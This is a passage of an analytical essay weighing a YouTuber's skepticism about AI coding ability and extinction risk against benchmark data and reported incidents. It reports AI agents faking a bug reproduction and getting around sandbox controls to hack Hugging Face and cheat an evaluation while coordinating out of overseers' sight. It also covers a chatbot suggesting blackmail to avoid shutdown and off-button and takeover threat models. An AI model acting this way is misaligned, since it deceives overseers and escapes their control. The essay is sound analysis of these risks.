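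The companies' own experience is harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

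On balance, ThePrimeagen's view that AI was not "very useful yet" was accurate for experts in March 2025, but a year and a half later it was hard to defend as a general claim. He may still be right about himself, since an unusually fluent programmer has less time to save.

### The work that stays difficult

The skeptics' best evidence comes from work that a computer can't score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing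 a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to check its own work.

Epoch's staff chose the tasks, set the standard and graded the work, and a different employer might be less strict. The gap between the two models is still informative, because they looked equal on benchmarks but were 17 points apart on real work.

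METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because computers can't check such work quickly, which makes it hard to train models on it. Yet the models are improving at this work too. METR rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

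OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable figures for its own staff. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. They completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most, compared with a work week on METR's tests. In September OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement and the figures can both be true if much of OpenAI's work is not well defined.

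In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's, at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon, which he put at roughly 12 minutes, and 41 times Google's, which he put at roughly 9 minutes.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Employees ask for things that are vague or impossible, and if more than a fifth of requests fail for those reasons, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam acknowledges this objection and replies to it. His comparison also uses estimated METR figures rather than measured ones. The 50% figures depend less on the hard cases and still show a gap of ten times or more, so his main point holds. He also found that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied,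 though four months is a short time for a trend.

At Google DeepMind in October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A single sentence of correction presumably counts as steering, so people didn't necessarily do 88% of the work. Still, only about one change in eight went through without a person's guidance, at a company with some of the best models and good reason to let them work alone. Willison, who works alone on many of his projects, has handed more of his coding to AI than most programmers. He wrote in November that coding agents now open pull requests for most of his changes, but he still describes revising each one until the feature is complete (Willison, 2026).

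Research on code quality supports Brown's worry about technical debt. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but this advantage disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. However, the projects used tools from 2024 and 2025, and the data did not include each team's reasons for adopting Cursor. A team planning a burst of new features might adopt Cursor and might have written messy code even without it.

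An agent sent Luu a video as proof that it had reproduced a bug. He was suspicious, tried it by hand, and discovered that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the reproduction. He still thinks agents are most valuable for testing. But he observes that software seems to be worse than ever, although reaching a given level of quality has never taken less effort. If he is right, many companies are using the saved effort to build more features.

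The verdicts on the main claims differ a good deal.

| Claim | Date | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI like Devin can never replace experienced engineers | 2024 | At Google DeepMind, 88% of changes still needed a person in October 2026 | True so far; "never" remains a guess |
| Models do not debug real code very well | February 2025 | Models found subtle bugs in Datasette in September 2026 | Out of date |
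| Contest rankings come from stored answers | February 2025 | OpenAI's system solved 12 of 12 new problems at the 2025 ICPC | Wrong |
| Benchmark scores do not show what AI is worth at work | February 2025 | Maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed; no model met Epoch's staff standard | Still right |
| AI is not very useful to expert programmers | March 2025 | 19% slower in early 2025; probably faster by 2026 | Right then, doubtful now |
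| AI-written code leaves debt behind | March 2025 | More warnings and complexity in projects that adopted Cursor | Supported for 2024 and 2025 tools |
| Agents fail at nearly all freelance work | Late 2025 | Best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | Out of date |

The claims that later proved wrong were about what models could not do, mostly in work that a computer can check. Those that held up concerned how to measure AI's value and the parts of a programmer's job that come before and after writing code.

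### What Brown said in 2026

Quincy Larson interviewed Brown in early February 2026, about two months after agents began to work, in Karpathy's view. The notes freeCodeCamp published with the interview list "hype versus the utility" of language models and coding agents as the first topic, so Brown still distinguished hype from utility and granted that there was some utility.

Brown had changed his mind most about models' debugging ability, which he had doubted a year before. In the report that he and Larson discussed, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 had found hundreds of serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The notes describe the model as good at finding bugs "with fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, and they link an older paper on language models that were already good at it. That makes the result sound like an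 improvement to a known technique. Anthropic made the bolder claim that Claude read the code and reasoned about where it might break, for instance by studying an earlier fix and looking for places where it hadn't been applied. Brown could accept the report and still doubt that models repair code well.

He seems to have kept his general account of how the models work. He brought up Ted Chiang's 2023 essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", which compares a language model to an image file that saves space by discarding detail. In this account, the model stores an approximate copy of its training text and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. That fits the invented quotations and imaginary features that people complain about, but it fits much less well with the perfect score on twelve new contest problems, which was already five months old at the time of the interview.

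Brown also kept his distrust of people who announce breakthroughs, and the main example in the interview was Karpathy. On January 30 Karpathy had praised Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, and that evening he had defended himself against accusations of overhyping it. The next day someone showed that a security breach had exposed his private information. By February 2 Fortune was quoting him calling Moltbook "a dumpster fire" and advising people not to run such software on their computers. Three weeks later he made his statement about coding agents. A viewer of the interview would have had good reason to discount that statement, but Karpathy based it on his own daily work, whereas he had judged Moltbook by the posts he read there.

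Brown's other idea came from the writer Cory Doctorow, who distinguishes writing code, which is making something that runs well, from software engineering, which is making something that fails well. For example, engineering a payment system includes making sure it doesn't charge customers twice when the network drops. Browne reached a similar distinction six months later, and the studies of merged changes suggest that agents were weakest at engineering in this sense. This is a stronger position than "NEVER" because people can use it to test the next model, for instance by cutting the network connection halfway through a payment and seeing what happens.

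Brown's career advice in the interview implies that he still expected companies to pay for experienced developers. He suggested looking for jobs at smaller companies and recommended consulting as an alternative for programmers who face age discrimination. At the time, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was below 5%, and METR had not found a model that could be relied on to do a day's work. Both measurements have since changed more than most people on either side of the argument expected, so the interview is a better guide to how Brown reasons than to what he would say about Fable 5.2.

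## From weak capability to low risk

Brown's doubts about AI reach beyond programming. On October 13, 2025, he posted a video whose title begins "No, AI Will Not Doom Us All" and ends with a call to tackle real AI problems. According to its description (Internet of Bugs, 2025), the video gives his view of the "AI Doomer" movement, especially people who agree with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published a month earlier. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses the book's argument that superintelligent AI, which beats people at nearly every mental task, could destroy all humans within the lifetimes of people alive now. Soares wants the United States, China and other countries to act together to stop it.

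After viewers raised a study in the comments, Brown answered with a follow-up that called it a "bad study" in the title. In the description of his late 2025 video *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he accused the science channels SciShow, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill of spreading false stories about AI's "lethality", "inevitability" and "exceptionalism", and dismissed the extinction theory as "unsupported nonsense".

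### The argument in outline

Brown spends less than seven minutes of the October video on whether AI could kill everyone. He covers it in three chapters, "Why the AIs can't kill us all" (19 seconds), "The Last-Ditch Off-Button" (about two and a half minutes) and "Stupidity of Scenarios you're supposed to believe" (four minutes). The other chapters are mostly about the AI industry's behavior and the harms AI already causes.

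These titles, the links he supplied and his newsletters form one argument. Today's AI systems fail at ordinary work, and making them bigger will not turn them into AGI. Only a far more capable AI could kill everyone. People could switch off a misbehaving AI or cut its power. The published stories about how AI would destroy humanity are not believable. So viewers should worry about something else.

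Brown may have put some of this differently on camera. He doesn't say in his newsletters that a catastrophe would require far more capable AI, but the weakness of present systems is reassuring only if that is true. Another YouTuber makes this premise explicit, according to the summary in Learning Library's *Calming the AI Doom Narrative*, arguing that language models handle only short, well-defined tasks that people give them and lack the independent, strategic behavior that an existential threat would require.

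### Weak systems and scaling

Yudkowsky and Soares argue about what would happen if someone built a system that doesn't exist yet, so an agent that botches a spreadsheet in 2025 doesn't contradict them. A defender of Brown can reply that present failures are evidence about timing, because an industry whose agents can't finish an hour's work is probably not about to produce a superintelligence. That is reasonable, but the evidence goes out of date. On METR's tests, the length of tasks that agents could finish with a 50% success rate grew from under an hour in early 2025 to about a work week in late 2026, so anyone who was reassured because agents could do only short tasks should reconsider.

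*The Problem*, a statement of the case for extinction risk, uses the board game Go to show how quickly a weak AI can become strong. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player in three days. But Go is ideal for this kind of training because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. Agents have improved fastest at work that a computer can score, so Go is a poor guide to how fast AI may improve at running a company or planning a war, though a good one for contest puzzles.

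Brown seems to have made the opposite point with nuclear physics. To rebut the comparison between AI and nuclear power, he listed sources on the discovery of the neutron in 1932, the announcement of fission in January 1939, the bombings of August 1945 and the first neural networks, which date from the 1940s. He probably meant that nuclear weapons arrived within a few years of the key discovery, while neural networks have been around for 80 years. But physicists studied radioactivity for more than four decades, starting in 1896, before anyone knew that a bomb was possible, and then built one in less than seven years. Decades of slow progress therefore don't rule out rapid progress later.

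On scaling, Brown linked to an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, titled "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research". Sutskever does support him on that point, but he also guessed in the interview that a system able to learn as well as a person, and later to surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away, and he had founded a company to build one. Brown also cited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has doubted scaling for years but still signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months.

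Brown's two sources agree with him that bigger models are not enough, but neither concludes that people can stop worrying. Even the 70-year estimate he liked in March 2025 puts AGI within the lifetime of many of today's schoolchildren. If the extinction argument is right about what such a system would do, a long delay gives people time to prepare but does not remove the danger.

He also criticized SciShow for leaving out the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The statement lists dangers such as disinformation and mass unemployment and doesn't mention extinction, but it opens with a warning that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities", quoted in fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay that sides with Brown. Brown can recommend the statement without accepting every word of it, but its signatories did not think that present harms were a reason to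 doubt future capability.

### How much ability a catastrophe needs

*Slopworld 2035*, a story with a long analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how AI that stays dumber than people could still destroy humanity through hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism. In the story, the danger comes from people relying on AI for work it does badly. The author considers this scenario unlikely and also dismisses most tales of superintelligent takeover.

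Brown has the same worry on a smaller scale. In February 2025 he told his readers that language models did as badly as a person with some degree of dementia on a test for mental decline, and called this another reason not to trust them with important decisions. Yet it is hard to see how bad decisions would kill everybody. People notice when bridges fall or harvests fail, and a slow decline gives them years to change course. The story gives more reason to expect serious damage than extinction.

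A malicious person could also do the planning and use AI for a skill they lack. The AI would then only have to be good enough at that skill, and agents are already good at finding flaws in software. Brown wrote that he was "FAR more terrified" of what a bad actor, or an incompetent OpenAI employee, could cause a language model to do than of AI becoming self-aware or escaping into the internet.

How plausible Brown's premise is therefore depends on how bad the catastrophe is. It is fairly plausible for extinction, because very few people want to kill everyone, and reaching every island and remote valley would be extremely difficult. It is much less plausible for an attack that kills a million people, which a fairly capable AI and a determined group might manage together.

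### The off button

The physical case for the off button is good. The best language models run on specialized computers in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. Brown's links on blackouts and the power needs of data centers suggest that by "off button" he partly meant the electricity supply. People also make the chips, repair the cooling and run the power stations. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working, so it would first need machines that could replace the people who keep it running.

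To use the off button, however, people have to notice the problem in time, know which computers to switch off, control those computers and agree to accept the losses from a shutdown. *Un-unpluggability* describes several ways this could fail. A system might gain power faster than anyone could react, even with access to the switch, or people might depend on it too much to do without it. The paper also discusses who "we" are when someone says that we can unplug it, and how we would agree to do so. It mainly recommends not building systems that people couldn't unplug.

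Dependence is the easiest of these to picture. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. An official would want to be very sure before deliberately causing an outage like that by shutting down an AI because some records looked suspicious. The company that ran the AI would also lose its income and would probably insist that nothing was wrong.

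Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture, gave a different objection on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023, using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If somebody switches the robot off, the coffee doesn't arrive. A machine good enough at planning would therefore try to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it didn't fear death or hate anyone.

In April 2025, Brown linked to a study that might serve as a reply. Researchers at MIT found that none of the models they examined had consistent preferences, and that the models' stated views varied greatly with the wording of the question. Brown called the study a really interesting look at "the alignment problem", a phrase he said he hated. A system without settled values seems unlikely to scheme for its own survival, but Leahy's robot needs only an instruction, which anyone who uses an agent supplies, and enough ability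 to see what stands in the way.

Noticing the problem may be harder than pressing the button, and Brown has given one of the best reasons to think so. In February 2025 he described a programmer's demonstration of a coding model with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone had deliberately trained into it. He had spent his career learning to read compiled programs when he couldn't trust the source code, but he knew of no comparable skill for finding a backdoor in a language model. Most of all, it scared him that nobody seemed able to tell the altered model from the clean one. Three weeks later he cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, which made him feel "a little bit better (just a little bit, though)".

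People who fear losing control of AI start from the same observation, that nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its numbers. They also claim that ordinary training can produce unwanted objectives by accident. Brown accepted the observation, so the disagreement is about the claim. The experiment can't settle it, because the researchers gave the model its objective on purpose.

The off button also works best when one company runs the AI on its own computers. Some developers release their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and nobody can recall them or switch off every copy. The best models are not usually released this way, so most of Brown's argument holds for now.

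His premise that people can switch off an AI is strongest if the AI misbehaves early, visibly and in its owner's data center. Each of those conditions becomes less certain as the AI gets better at planning, so this premise depends partly on his other one, that AI will stay weak.

### The scenarios

Brown's description links to one scenario, AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In their story, an American company uses coding agents to speed up its own research, and the AI soon surpasses the researchers. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, the AI pretends to be loyal until it has enough robots and factories, and then kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

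It's fair to find such a story hard to believe, because adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

But an outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. A bank may fail in thousands of ways, each of them improbable, and regulators still have good reason to expect that some banks will fail. To show that extinction is implausible, Brown would need an objection that applies to all or most of the routes to it. The off button is such an objection, so it is a better argument than any complaint about a particular story. Some parts of AI 2027 have also held up better than he might have expected. Coding agents improved quickly, and AI companies use them in their own research. The later steps, in which the AI deceives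 its makers and seizes power, are still conjecture.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future, shares some of Brown's impatience with loose versions of the argument. In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, she said the basic outline doesn't seem to work, because the rest of the world together might defeat a smart AI with bad goals. She asked for a more detailed and quantitative argument, whereas Brown abandoned the conclusion.

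He also compared "Death from AI" with "Death From Above". The links under that heading cover the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, left by the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs; spending on asteroid defense; and the safety record of airlines. He seems to be contrasting a remote catastrophe with a familiar danger that people reduce through steady work. The asteroid comparison is flawed because scientists can count craters and track large asteroids, so they know that an impact of that size happens roughly once in 100 million years, but there is no such record for AI. Companies are also spending enormous sums to make AI more capable, while nobody is steering asteroids towards the Earth.

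### The worm of 1988

Brown made his best-known remark about AI escaping from human control eight months before the video, in his newsletter of February 10, 2025, where he discussed a paper on whether AI systems could copy themselves. The researchers tested two models that anyone could download. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, created a separate, working copy of itself in 50% of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, did so in 90%. The researchers warned that a chain of copies could evade shutdown and lead to "an uncontrolled population of AIs".

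Brown pointed out that the researchers had told the models to try. He wrote that people who have been around for a while call a program that copies itself a "worm", and that such programs date back to the Morris worm of 1988. He worries about many things in AI safety, but "escaping into the Internet like Ultron in Avengers 2", a film in which an evil AI does just that, was "not in my top 100".

He was right that copying is an old trick and that the experiment doesn't show what a model would do without instructions. Model size also supported his argument, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in a common format and needs expensive graphics processors to run at a useful speed. A traditional worm can run on almost any computer, but a copied model would have far fewer machines to run on, and their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them.

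But the Morris worm carried only a short list of tricks, which stopped working once administrators had closed those holes. An agent that finds flaws for itself could look for new ones on each computer it reaches. In February 2025 Brown thought models couldn't debug real code very well, so he had little reason to fear such an agent. A year later he was discussing a model that had found hundreds of serious flaws.

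The Morris worm also supports Brown's view that an escaped program need not be a disaster, but not his suggestion that the idea belongs in films. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm in November 1988, and it spread much faster than he had expected. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. A simple program with no goals had escaped its maker's control, though people recovered within days.

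### Two estimates, multiplied

Brown's premises fall into two groups. Those about present failures and scaling make very capable AI seem far away. The off button and the criticism of scenarios make it seem less dangerous if it comes. As a simplification, a person's estimate of the risk over the next ten years is

chance of catastrophe ≈ chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe if such AI exists

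Here "very capable AI" means AGI or anything beyond it. The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't come from Brown or any survey.

| Chance of very capable AI within ten years | If the danger given such AI is 10% | If the danger given such AI is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.05% |

Suppose a viewer in 2025 thinks very capable AI has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of killing nearly everyone. Her overall estimate of that catastrophe is 0.5%. Then coding agents improve much faster than she expected, and she raises the chance of very capable AI to 50%. Her estimate of catastrophe rises to 5%, which most people would find alarming. Her view of how dangerous such AI would be has not changed, so her earlier calm depended on thinking it was far away.

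Another viewer puts the danger at 0.1% if such AI is built, perhaps because he thinks people could switch it off. If he too raises the chance of very capable AI from 5% to 50%, his overall estimate reaches only 0.05%, and even certainty that such AI was coming would raise it only to 0.1%. Benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to alarm him. To change his mind, he would need reasons to think that people could not keep control of a very capable system.

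In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that AI threatened human extinction, without assuming that AI was weak. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He was concerned that humanity's powers were outgrowing its systems of governance. Better agents would give him more reason to worry about governance, but would not contradict anything he said about extinction.

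By contrast, someone who largely agrees with Soares might put the danger from very capable AI at 90%, so even a 5% chance of such AI would mean an overall risk of 4.5%. Doubts about capability alone would make the risk comfortably low only if this person were almost certain that very capable AI was not coming. A survey in which 76% of researchers doubted scaling does not justify anything like that certainty.

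Brown relies on both estimates, and they are connected. If they were independent, progress should move him only a little and leave him fairly calm. But a person who judges the off button while picturing the Devin of 2024 may put the danger at 0.1%, then raise it to 1% when picturing an agent that works unsupervised for a week. If that person also raises the chance of very capable AI from 5% to 50%, the overall estimate goes from 0.005% to 0.5%, a hundredfold increase, although nobody has refuted the off-button argument.

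The formula also leaves out catastrophes that don't need very capable AI, such as one caused by a malicious person using a fairly good assistant. For someone with a very low estimate, the omitted risk can be larger than the risk in the table. Suppose this kind of catastrophe has a 0.02% chance of happening if very capable AI doesn't arrive. With a 95% chance that it doesn't arrive, the omitted risk is 0.019%, nearly four times the 0.005% in the table.

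Even tiny estimates of risk may deserve attention. Impacts as large as Chicxulub happen about once every 100 million years, so the chance of one in any given decade is about one in 10 million. Governments still pay people to look for asteroids. An estimate of 0.005% for AI is 500 times higher.

### When agents left their test environment

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was the first prominent test of Brown's view that escape was nonsense. During internal evaluations of how well a very capable research model could hack, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation. Willison summarized it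 as a model stealing the answers to its test, and noted that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work.

According to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack "an unprecedented cyber incident". According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the intruder gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. The damage seems to have been limited, though. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets.

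The researchers in the copying experiment had asked for the behavior, but nobody had asked for it in this incident, and that difference matters for Brown's argument. OpenAI staff had asked the models to attack practice targets, not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Isolation was keeping the models from a good score, so they removed it, much as Leahy's robot would stop somebody reaching for its switch. Models can do this without consistent values or a desire for freedom. According to YouTube Summaries' *OpenAI Pre-Release Model Autonomously Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Theo Browne stressed that the model was not trying to smuggle out its own parameters or break free for its own sake, but he still found the incident unsettling.

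The model also did not escape in the sense that Brown had mocked. As far as the published accounts show, it kept running on OpenAI's computers while it acted on other people's, so OpenAI could still turn it off, but only if someone realized that they should. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI began to investigate this early sign of trouble, but the agents still reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible.

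OpenAI later released more details. The agents had exchanged messages in hidden places and planned how to avoid detection. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who is skeptical of many claims about AI, discusses these details in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* He thinks stories about superintelligence breaking free primed commentators to overreact, and as an example he quotes a summary from the Dwarkesh Podcast that described three "secret AI civilizations" forming at OpenAI over three months. "Civilizations" is an exaggeration, but if the timing is right, agents were coordinating out of sight for far longer than a weekend, at a company that employs people to watch for this.

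Several security specialists found the poor supervision more striking than the hacking. Willison (2026) quoted Thomas Ptacek, who believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable tools, and that the episode surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's isolation was sounder. Willison (2026) also cited Martin Alderson's observation that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running strangers' code. So the incident is poor evidence that agents could break into a bank or an electricity company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were familiar. Brown said something similar about the worm.

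Ptacek's opinion helps Brown by making the incident less impressive as a sign of progress, but it also means that an AI doesn't need extraordinary ability to get out of a badly built enclosure. Agents were still failing at most freelance projects that month. The best publicly tested model matched the professional on fewer than one in six, although OpenAI's internal model was probably stronger. But an AI can be unreliable at ordinary work and still be good at breaking into computers, because it can tell at once whether a break-in has succeeded. Failure at ordinary work therefore doesn't show that an AI can't do anything dangerous.

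Others blamed OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer there, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the company had neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. She thought talk of models having their own intentions let OpenAI avoid responsibility. ThePrimeagen also blamed negligence. According to *OpenAI model accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, a summary of his video, he rejected the "terrifying AI singularity" reading and criticized OpenAI for apparently letting the experiment run over a weekend with nobody watching. Yet he called the model's behavior textbook "paper-clipping", after a thought experiment from the literature on extinction risk in which an AI destroys the world because someone told it to make paperclips.

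Khlaaf's explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because carelessness can cause loss of control. Brown treated the two as separate risks in 2025, when he said he feared an incompetent OpenAI employee far more than an AI escaping into the internet. In July 2026, carelessness led to such an escape. The problem also seems to extend beyond one company. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported in late August that Anthropic, Meta and other major AI companies had had similar incidents with their own agents. If careful engineering would prevent such incidents, several of the richest and most knowledgeable companies in the industry were not doing it.

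Brown does not appear to have commented on the incident, though he may have done so in a video or on social media. He could fairly answer that stealing the answers to a test is very far from killing eight billion people, and that both companies tightened their security afterwards. Nobody has shown that an agent can keep itself running against determined opposition, or obtain the factories and robots it would need to operate without people.

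The incident should still change some estimates. It adds little to the case that very capable AI is near, since tests had already shown that models were good at hacking. It gives more reason to raise the danger estimate, because it shows that skilled operators can fail to notice what their own agents are doing, and an off button is useless until they notice. It weakens a 0.1% estimate based on the belief that engineers would surely be watching, but not one based on the belief that an AI can't run a power station.

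## The claim that extinction warnings are marketing and a distraction

Part of Brown's case would hold up even if AI agents did everything their makers promised. He thinks AI companies profit from talk of godlike machines, and that this talk distracts from the damage AI already does and the people responsible for it. Critics of the industry had been arguing this for years. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

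### Volkswagen and accountability

In his October 2025 video, Brown compared "AI fraud" to Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Volkswagen had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and clean up the exhaust only during them. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud and sent two to prison. Internet of Bugs files its links on the scandal under "accountability", so Brown's point seems to be that when an AI system deceives people, the public should ask which executives allowed it. Talk of a machine escaping its makers' control can make the makers look like victims. Khlaaf made a similar complaint after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

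The Volkswagen comparison is a good argument about who should pay for damage. Volkswagen's staff cheated on purpose, whereas an AI company may not know what its model will do, but courts punish negligence as well as fraud. The comparison works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to hold a trial. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has to want rules that apply before the damage.

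Volkswagen got caught after outside researchers measured its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads and got very different results from the official tests. AI developers have a similar problem if a model behaves better when it is being tested, which is why people who fear loss of control ask for outside testing.

### Airlines and asteroids

Taken as an argument about priorities, Brown's comparison of asteroids with airlines means that people should work first on dangers that hurt someone every week. His examples of harm from AI include a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber, chatbots posing as therapists, and a man New York police jailed after a false facial recognition match. By late 2025 he could add seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of encouraging suicide and harmful delusions.

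Brown is right about asteroids. One Chicxulub-sized impact every 100 million years averages out to 80 deaths a year among the 8 billion people now alive, while airline accidents kill a few hundred people in a typical year. But for AI, even a 0.005% chance of extinction within ten years, the lowest estimate in the earlier illustration, averages out to 40,000 deaths a year. The analogy therefore supports Brown only if the chance is below roughly one in three million per decade, and the off-button argument is nowhere near strong enough to justify that much confidence.

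He could fairly object that the figure for AI is a guess, unlike the one for asteroids, and that multiplying a guess by 8 billion would let almost any imagined disaster outrank a real one. It also matters what the effort achieves. A police department could stop making arrests based only on facial recognition tomorrow, while researchers disagree about whether any current work would keep a superintelligence under control. These are good reasons to spend a lot on present harms, but not to spend nothing on preventing extinction. Investigators made flying safe by studying each crash and changing the rules afterwards, and nobody could do that after an AI disaster that killed everyone.

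### Why a company might advertise danger

The marketing argument is that a frightening story about a product also makes the product sound powerful. One famous example supports it well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, news spread that the model had hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get past a test that keeps out bots, and had pretended to be visually impaired. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) reports details that the popular version left out. The researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit, given it an account and a false human identity, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and prompted it when it lost track of the job.

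As with the Devin video, people heard that a machine had done something by itself and weren't told about the human help. The model did invent the excuse, but the episode was much weaker evidence of cunning than the story made it seem.

Attention is another motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, revived one that had flopped. It was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. As a YouTuber, he stood to gain from the exaggeration whether or not any AI company did.

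In the description of *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, Brown offers to explain why the heads of big technology companies "prefer you worry about a sci-fi apocalypse" to disinformation or mass unemployment. The evidence is mixed. Several of them signed a statement about extinction in 2023. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, says they have mostly softened their language since then. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) When a US senator asked Sam Altman whether he had meant jobs when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment. The paper also cites Anthropic's head of growth, who said that the company keeps adjusting its messages to seem "less over the top". Miotti and his co-authors run a campaign against superintelligence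 and have their own reasons for describing the companies as evasive. Still, a company that wanted the public to worry about an apocalypse would be unlikely to soften its warnings.

The industry's political spending supports the same conclusion. Super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, have attacked people who warn about AI as "doomers". Their backers include Meta and OpenAI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". But some of the industry also makes a version of Brown's accusation, with the super PACs claiming that the safety movement promotes regulation that would favor Anthropic.

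Some warnings do help sales. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Anthropic called its cybersecurity model Mythos too dangerous for general release, which is very good advertising for a security product. But the company also gave up revenue by holding the model back, so the announcement fits either a sales tactic or real caution. Only tests of the model can show whether it was dangerous.

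### SciShow and its sponsor

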